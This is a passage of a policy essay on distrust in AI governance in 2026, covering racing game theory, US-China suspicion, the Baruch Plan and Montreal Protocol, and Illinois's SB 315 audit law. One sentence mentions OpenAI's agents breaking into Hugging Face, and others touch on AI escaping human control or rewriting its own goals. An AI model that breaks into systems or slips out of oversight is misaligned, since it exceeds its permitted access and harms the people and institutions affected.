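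Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know how large the risk is. Real executives disagree about it, so one may think a slowdown is obviously sensible while the other thinks it is a waste of money. The model also leaves out concern for the public, which would make a slowdown easier to sustain.

### Distrust between companies

David Krueger's description of AI executives to Canadian parliamentarians fits an assurance game. He said they are frightened of what they are about to build and want something to "defuse the race", but generally don't believe that anything can. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he summed up part of their reasoning as "If we don't do it, somebody else will." He thinks they are mistaken, because governments could stop everyone at once by controlling the supply of AI chips. He also said that some executives want a great deal of money, or even want AI to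 replace humanity. Assurances about rivals would not restrain those executives.

Secrecy makes the companies' distrust harder to overcome. A company can see the models its rivals release but not the ones they use internally. Fudenberg and Koh found that at intermediate risk a slowdown lasts only if the delay between building a model and releasing it is short enough. During a long delay, a cheating firm can build a large lead before its rival knows to respond. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could help rivals find out sooner, if the evaluators were free to tell them what they saw.

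The leading companies are also close together. A company six months ahead could wait for proof that the others had slowed down and still be in first place, but one six weeks ahead would lose its lead while it waited. Altman said on 30 November that OpenAI's slowdown had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If his rivals believed him, they had a reason to think OpenAI would hold back, but few of them could check his claim.

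### Distrust between the United States and China

Chinese officials and commentators mostly read Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold China back. When a reporter asked about it, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Beijing Daily wrote in *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) that the essay only appeared to oppose "involution", a Chinese term for ruinous competition in which nobody gets ahead. Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), in *Global Times*, reported that Chinese experts thought Amodei's call to slow down and Speaker Johnson's refusal were both aimed at containing China.

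That last reading is close to cynicism, because it treats opposite American policies as evidence of one motive. But there was a sound objection to Amodei's terms. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that Amodei asked Washington to control chip exports and to stop China from using foreign data centres remotely. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

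Suppose, using the scores from the first table, that a slowdown that keeps China in second place is worth only 2.5 points to China instead of 4, while racing against a restrained United States is still worth 3. China would then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which it does better by racing whatever the United States does, so no assurance of American sincerity would help. But the same chip controls make restraint less risky for the United States, because China would gain less by cheating if it had fewer chips.

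American officials had suspicions too. Days before Amodei's essay appeared, the FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, or training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. According to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, Trump said that people who spread fears about AI were playing into the hands of others, and that those others "could also be China". He and *Global Times* disagreed about who would benefit from a slowdown.

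Chinese officials acknowledge that AI is dangerous. Mint reports that the country's cyberspace regulator has called for monitoring whether AI might outgrow human control. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said their countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But Chinese officials also see the United States as part of the danger. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's political system and infrastructure. That fear gives China a reason to want American restraint, but also a reason to catch up with the United States.

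Some influential Chinese scientists reject a general slowdown even if America joins in. At a forum in Hong Kong after Amodei's second essay, Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said, "Development is paramount." Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to letting powerful people with vested interests set the pace. However, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gao would restrict systems able to rewrite their own goals, and that Gong wants the law to require developers to report incidents. For China, a ban on one kind of system may therefore be closer to an assurance game than a general slowdown is.

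These are public statements by people with positions to protect, so they are weak evidence of what either government would accept in private. The governments have also agreed to little that either can check. Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should take part in military decisions appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries' AI dialogue would meet by November, but it does not appear to have met at that month's summit.

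### Wanting restraint and thinking that nobody else does

Negotiators also need the public's consent, and many people distrust whoever would negotiate. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who called the executives' warnings "part fundraising" and partly a way to justify their existence. Voters who agree with him may want AI to slow down and still see a pact among AI companies as a cartel. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, and a later president can abandon an informal promise, so Americans' distrust of their own leaders gives China a reason to doubt that American restraint would last.

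Many members of a group can also be wrong about what the others think or want, which social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. In the classic study, conducted at Princeton University in the early 1990s, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that students were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they thought the average student was. Over the autumn, the men tended to bring their private opinions into line with the drinking culture, while the women mostly kept their opinions and continued to go along with the culture. *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022) explains that such a mistake can last because students share their opinions with a few friends, but the whole campus sees them drink.

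The same error affects politics on a much larger scale. In 2024, Peter Andre and colleagues published a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries, in which 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change. On average, respondents thought only 43 percent of people in their country would.

AI developers may be making a similar mistake, since outsiders see their product launches but not their misgivings. Suppose 80 percent of developers would hold back if they expected the others to, but each believes that only half would. Half is below the two-thirds threshold, so they all race, and seeing everyone race confirms their belief. If Coxon's account of executives' private fears is accurate, it would fit this pattern. The employees' letter of July 2026 may have helped correct the mistake, because it let more than a thousand people see that others shared their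 wish for a slower pace.

The remedy doesn't work on a cynic, whose estimate stays at 50 percent no matter how many people sign. But that estimate may be right. Axios cites a Stanford report in which more than 80 percent of people in China were optimistic about AI, compared with only 39 percent of Americans. That doesn't show that Chinese people oppose precautions, but Americans shouldn't assume that others share their fears.

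### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, President Truman's negotiator, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onward. The authority would inspect all countries, and no member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

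Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then settle the controls. The Soviet government saw the American plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly on atomic weapons. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium and stop its research at once, while the United States would keep its bombs for a transition of uncertain length and its knowledge permanently. The Soviet government also expected America's allies to dominate the authority. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific.

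Each side was asking the other to restrain itself alone, the outcome with the worst score in the table. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

It is less certain that distrust caused the failure. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and his spies had obtained details of the American design. Many historians doubt that he would have accepted any plan that left him without one. If he wanted a bomb even in a world where America had none, he was in a prisoner's dilemma, and a more trustworthy American offer would not have changed his mind.

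### The Montreal Protocol

Suspicion was also common in the talks on protecting the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, while European countries did much less. In 1986 DuPont, an American company and the world's largest CFC producer, announced its support for international limits. Some Europeans suspected that American firms had substitutes ready and wanted a treaty to create a market for them.

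They were right that DuPont had an interest, but probably wrong that it had a secret substitute. The company had largely stopped its research on alternatives in the early 1980s because they would have been too expensive to sell. It also feared that Congress would restrict only American producers and leave the market to Europeans. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community nevertheless signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

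| | Atomic weapons, 1946 | CFCs, 1987 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Two destroyed cities | A measured loss of ozone, with the cause still in dispute | Real incidents, but no agreement on the chance of catastrophe |
| Verification | Inspectors inside secret military programmes | Production reports and air samples | Access to data centres and internal models |
| Substitutes | None with the same military power | Other chemicals, within a few years | Less capable AI, for some uses |
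| Parties that had to agree | Mainly two | Dozens of countries, but few producers | Mainly two countries and a handful of companies |

The strength of the evidence of danger does not explain why one agreement succeeded and the other failed. It was clear in 1946 that atomic bombs could destroy cities, yet those talks failed. British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, but the measurements that firmly linked it to CFCs became public only after governments had signed the ozone agreement. They agreed to a partial cut and regular reviews of the science, and in 1990 they decided to phase CFCs out completely. The number of parties doesn't explain the difference either, since the talks that failed had only two essential parties.

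Verification mattered more. Katzke and Futerman describe research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets. Governments could report their CFC production without revealing such secrets, and scientists could test the air without anyone's permission. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. AI falls between arms and CFCs in how easily compliance can be checked. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project by its enormous data centres, though they concede that more efficient methods might make it easier to hide.

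Substitutes made restraint easier, whereas giving up the bomb meant losing military power. Frontier AI has commercial and military uses, and a weaker model would not be an equal replacement for a company or an army.

The Montreal negotiators also wrote rules to address the fear of acting alone. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries that together used two-thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries that stayed out, which made staying out less profitable. Europeans could therefore sign while still suspecting DuPont, because the treaty would not bind them unless most of the market was bound too. An AI treaty could similarly limit American and Chinese developers only once both countries had ratified it. That would protect each country from being the only one to join, though not from a partner that joined and then cheated.

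## When does distrust lead to better rules, and when to none?

Distrust of AI companies tends to improve rules when it targets a particular weakness, such as companies judging their own safety, and when people trust someone else to do the judging. If they also distrust every possible regulator, they may get no rules at all. Illinois turned distrust into a better rule in 2026, when it became the first American state to require yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers. The tobacco industry, by contrast, used doubt to delay regulation for decades.

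### Rules for companies that nobody trusts

In computer security, "zero trust" means that a network checks every user and device each time, including those already inside it. In August 2023 three American advocacy groups (AI Now, Accountable Tech and EPIC) applied the idea to regulation. AI Now Institute's *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023) blames a "toxic arms race" among a few unaccountable companies for the direction AI has taken. The groups proposed three principles:

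- Governments should start by enforcing the laws they already have.
- New laws should draw bright lines that are easy to administer, such as outright bans on the worst uses.
- At every stage of a system's life, the company should have to prove that it is not harmful.

The third principle puts the burden of proof on companies instead of regulators, as the law already does for new medicines. Regulators would no longer need to decide whether Sam Altman is sincere, because they would require the same proof from every company. But nobody can test every use of a general-purpose model, so a strict demand for proof could amount to a ban.

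Distrust also makes people read proposals closely. In *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, Sarah Myers West of AI Now observes that OpenAI's calls for regulation always included a qualifier, such as a capability threshold, that exempted its existing products. Anyone can check this against OpenAI's proposals.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill made the best-known argument for this approach in her 2002 BBC lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She distinguished trust, an attitude towards someone, from trustworthiness, which depends on whether that person is honest, competent and reliable. She argued that people need evidence that helps them trust only those who are trustworthy. More trust is not a sensible goal in itself, because people who trust a swindler would be better off trusting less. On this view, the low trust in AI executives that pollsters found in September 2026 is a problem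 only if the executives are more trustworthy than people think.

O'Neill was also wary of audits. She thought British regulators had burdened doctors and teachers with targets and records that measured whatever was easiest to measure, without making anyone more trusting. She preferred "intelligent accountability", in which independent people with enough time and experience judge the substance of the work. A law that requires audits can therefore fail even if every company complies with it.

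### What research on capture adds

Many people who distrust the companies expect them to shape any new rules, and some conclude that there should be none. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others. This is nearly the reverse of the popular accusation that companies want heavy rules to crush their rivals.

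In 15 of the 17 interviews, the expert mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine control of the information that reaches officials. These opinions do not measure how often capture happens, but they suggest remedies. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government, independent funding for research, and better access to policymakers for civil society.

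Even a rule captured by industry may be worth having. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation or an entirely new system would, from weak capture, which reduces a rule's benefit but does not eliminate it. If OpenAI persuaded a legislature to replace monthly safety inspections with yearly ones, that would be weak capture, and abolishing the inspections would make things worse. Someone who opposes a rule because of capture needs to show that the capture is strong.

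### Illinois's compulsory audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to Pluribus News' *Blue states push toward de facto national AI safety standard* (2026), a catastrophic event is one that kills or badly hurts over 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report dangerous incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger.

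From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent auditor to check every year whether each company follows its framework. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law sets competence requirements for auditors, screens them for conflicts of interest and provides for publication of their reports. Companies must also run an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns, and give those employees monthly updates on what happened to the concerns. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from requiring companies to document their precautions to requiring them to show that the precautions work.

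Distrust of AI companies was one of the arguments for Illinois's AI safety law. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a non-profit that helped shape the bill, complained that AI companies "grade their own homework". Governor Pritzker also distrusted many federal politicians. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), he accuses them of being captive to special interests that profit from having no regulation, and warns against letting "a handful of actors" evade accountability.

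The sponsors also made arguments that did not depend on distrust. Senator Mary Edly-Allen said Illinois should not wait for Congress and, according to Governing, that the state needed a road map "to prevent catastrophic risks". Representative Daniel Didech said someone had already used AI to attack a water utility. He wanted safeguards so that "everyday people can trust that these technologies are safe". His position is close to O'Neill's, since he hoped to earn trust by giving people grounds for it.

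The Illinois audit bill passed the Senate by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, so we cannot tell from the vote which argument worked. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, after what Moore (2026) describes as months of hearings and closed-door negotiations. New York's legislature had earlier passed a similar audit requirement, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it disappeared from the final law amid industry influence. New Yorkers presumably distrusted AI companies too, so distrust was not enough. The support of two leading companies may have mattered more in Illinois, although trade groups opposed the audits there as well.

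One doubter improved the bill by pointing out a real gap, and his objection was specific enough for the sponsors to fix it. On 13 May the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said in committee that he saw nothing to prevent "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that amendments a week later specified who could carry out an audit, what it should include and how to protect trade secrets.

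Other objections were harder to satisfy. Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audits an expensive requirement for firms with few or no lawyers. Few such firms reach the $500 million revenue threshold. He replied that this would soon be "not that much money" in AI, and that companies building on open-source models could fall within the definition of a frontier developer. His point about revenue is a good reason to review the threshold regularly, but it doesn't justify exempting today's largest companies from audits.

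People who distrust OpenAI had some reason to be suspicious. WIRED reports that the company had earlier supported an Illinois bill to shield AI developers from liability for catastrophic harm. One such bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), would have protected any developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. It stalled in May. Schweikert reports that the amendments to SB 315, which drew on requests from Anthropic, Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency, also postponed the deadline from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that the bill created no civil liability.

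The largest weakness is that the auditor compares a company's conduct with the company's own framework. As Wisor told Dougherty, a company can do everything it promised and still release something dangerous. O'Neill's complaint about audits applies here, because following a weak plan perfectly is easy to measure and proves little. The penalties are also small. A repeat offence costs at most $3 million, or 0.6 percent of the revenue of the smallest company subject to an audit. Still, an auditor's published report would give outsiders an independent account, which they lacked in August, when they had to take OpenAI's word for its own pause.

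In September, California's governor signed a related law that, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI's risks. If the assessors develop common methods, they could help answer the industry group TechNet's complaint that Illinois was asking auditors for subjective judgements without national standards.

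### Do distrustful people want more regulation?

In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), a classic economics paper, Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer found that countries where people trust one another less tend to have more regulation. Their explanation is that people who expect businesses to cheat ask the state to control those businesses, even when they know the state is corrupt. Distrust can therefore increase the number of rules without improving them.

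The best recent test for AI gives this idea little support. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, each respondent chose between proposals in nine pairs, all for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, came from government or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. This let the researchers measure how much each feature changed people's choices.

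Respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. They were also about 3 points more likely to choose one written by government than one written by technology firms, and about 3 points more likely to choose an international proposal than a national one. Only about 61 percent of respondents passed a demanding attention check, but the results were much the same when the researchers excluded those who failed.

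The figures on trust come from before the experiment, when respondents rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". Those who trusted technology firms scored 0.133 points higher than those with low trust, after the researchers adjusted for age, education, perceived risk and other characteristics. If distrust of the firms drove the demand for rules, those who trusted them should have scored lower.

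That difference is tiny and may be due to chance. With a standard error of 0.080, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in ten even if trust made no difference. The table stars the result as significant at the 5 percent level, but the numbers don't support that, and Lundgren and Tallberg's text correctly calls the link not significant. The link looked stronger when they divided people only into those who agreed and those who didn't. People with high trust then had about 30 percent higher odds of agreeing, a difference that would arise by chance only about one time in 40. They had not planned either analysis in advance, so both results need confirmation.

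The study therefore counts against the simple claim that distrust makes people want regulation, though it does not show that trusting companies does. Perceived risk mattered far more. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.634 points higher than those who saw it as more of an opportunity. Distrust might still work indirectly by making AI seem riskier, and an analysis that holds perceived risk constant would hide that effect.

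The question also didn't say who would do the regulating. Someone who trusts Google can agree that AI requires regulation and expect Google to write the rules. When people in the experiment had to choose who should write them, those with low trust in technology firms preferred government more strongly than those with high trust, though even the trusting group leaned slightly towards government. So distrust of companies may affect whom people want to write the rules more than whether they want rules. The zero-trust argument depends on distrust having this effect, since its supporters ask for binding law in place of promises.

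### When people distrust the regulator too

Having government write the rules helps less with people who distrust government. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, trust in government had no clear effect on whether people thought AI required regulation, but those who trusted government less had a weaker preference for government-written rules. People in Brazil slightly preferred technology firms, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to alternatives where the state is less able to govern a complicated technology.

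Americans still want government to write the rules, although two-thirds of them doubt that its policies will ensure appropriate use of AI. A politician can easily exploit this combination by reminding voters that the companies want the rules, which makes the rules look corrupt, and that officials would enforce them, which makes them look useless. Each suspicion is reasonable by itself, but with both, people can reject any law without saying what is wrong with it.

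The evidence that cynicism also makes people give up on politics is weaker than its critics fear. Claes de Vreese and Holli Semetko studied Denmark's 2000 referendum on joining the euro and found that news coverage of campaign strategy made people more cynical but did not keep them from voting. In 1968 the sociologist William Gamson proposed that distrust mobilises people who believe they can influence events. Later studies have given his idea mixed support, but it would explain why two people with equally low opinions of OpenAI might respond differently, one by joining a campaign for audits and the other by staying at home. The second person would need a reason to think the campaign could succeed, which more proof of OpenAI's faults would not provide.

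### Doubt as a product

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how American industries used doubt to avoid regulation. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". In December 1953, after researchers had linked smoking to cancer, the heads of the largest tobacco companies had met in New York and turned to a public relations firm. In January they published a statement in hundreds of newspapers promising to support research into smoking and health. They paid for real science, some of it on other causes of disease, and kept telling the public that it was an open question whether smoking caused cancer.

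Tobacco companies didn't have to prove that cigarettes were safe to keep selling them. As long as the question seemed unsettled, legislators had a reason to wait. In 2006 a federal judge, relying heavily on internal documents, ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades. Congress didn't give the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco until 2009.

Some of the same people later cast doubt on global warming. The physicist Frederick Seitz helped distribute research money for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds and then co-founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which disputed climate science. Oreskes and Conway think he and his closest allies acted mainly because they were hostile to government regulation and saw it as a step towards socialism. Sincere people can therefore take part in a campaign to manufacture doubt.

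In his 2018 paper *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, concluded that most skepticism about superintelligence was honest intellectual debate. But he saw great potential for companies to exploit it, because they would have a strong profit motive to play down the danger and avoid regulation. He expected them to succeed because the subject is inherently uncertain and they would have plenty of genuine skeptics to quote.

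Baum was only partly right about the companies. By September 2026 the heads of several AI companies were warning the public themselves, whereas the large tobacco companies publicly disputed the link between smoking and cancer for decades. But other parts of the AI industry behaved more as he expected. In 2025 Marc Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict state AI laws.

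However, spending money to oppose a law is ordinary lobbying. To show that someone is manufacturing doubt about AI, critics would need evidence like the tobacco papers, in which people privately admit what they deny in public. Nobody has published such papers about those who dismiss AI risk. An opponent of regulation may not need to manufacture doubt, because he can quote honest doubters and leave out the regulations they support.

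### Honest doubt and the rules it supports

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. Companies may build better models quickly, but hospitals, banks and factories take much longer to reorganise their work around them. The paper also rejects the idea that a more intelligent system must escape human control. Engineers already restrain powerful machines with access limits, monitoring and fail-safes, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect these methods to keep improving.

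They published this before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack could support their optimism, since better access controls might have stopped it, or it could be a sign that companies in a hurry won't apply the controls this optimism depends on. Either way, they gave reasons that events can strengthen or weaken, and the tobacco industry took care to avoid giving reasons of that kind.

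Their doubt does not lead them to oppose all rules. They recommend policies that would help whether or not they are right:

- developers should report serious incidents, and the law should protect whistleblowers and independent researchers
- governments should hire technical experts, pay for research on AI's risks and build early-warning systems
- defenders, such as the people who secure software, should get help in using AI themselves

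They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful models in a few hands through licences or limits on open-source releases. They think these measures would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power and would leave society exposed if a single safeguard failed. Their conclusion follows from this argument, and they would hold it whoever profited, although it would suit a company that sells open models.

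In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote an article in the magazine *Asterisk* with Daniel Kokotajlo and others behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years and may kill everyone. The two groups still disagreed about where AI was heading, but agreed that transparency, auditing and incident reporting would help. The Illinois law includes all three. A legislator who quotes *AI as Normal Technology* against such a law is using Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt to oppose measures they support.

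### What separates the two outcomes

Doubt is most useful when evidence or a change in the proposal can satisfy it. Curran asked who the auditors would be, and the sponsors wrote an answer into the bill. By contrast, the tobacco companies kept calling for more research after the Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer. A cynic can also support a good rule, since an audit does not require him to believe anything the company says. But AI companies favoured SB 315, so a cynic who rejected every measure they backed would have had to vote against it.

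People also need an enforcer they trust at least slightly more than the companies. In Illinois, the attorney general enforces the law and the auditor must be independent, so the public need not rely on a single institution. WIRED reports that companies might choose auditors from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR. Auditors could still lose the public's trust if most of their income came from the companies. The White House accord similarly requires an outside auditor, but no authority can punish a company that ignores this requirement.

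Finally, somebody has to have a proposal ready. Illinois legislators borrowed most of SB 315 from California and New York, and after months of hearings the bill went from its announcement on 13 May to its final vote on 27 May. When Coxon's warning spread in September, Congress had little time before the elections and no bill with comparable support. Having a proposal was not enough, however. Sanders and Casar had a plan to ban superintelligence, but it would have stopped the companies' most ambitious work, whereas SB 315 required them to let an auditor check promises they had already made.
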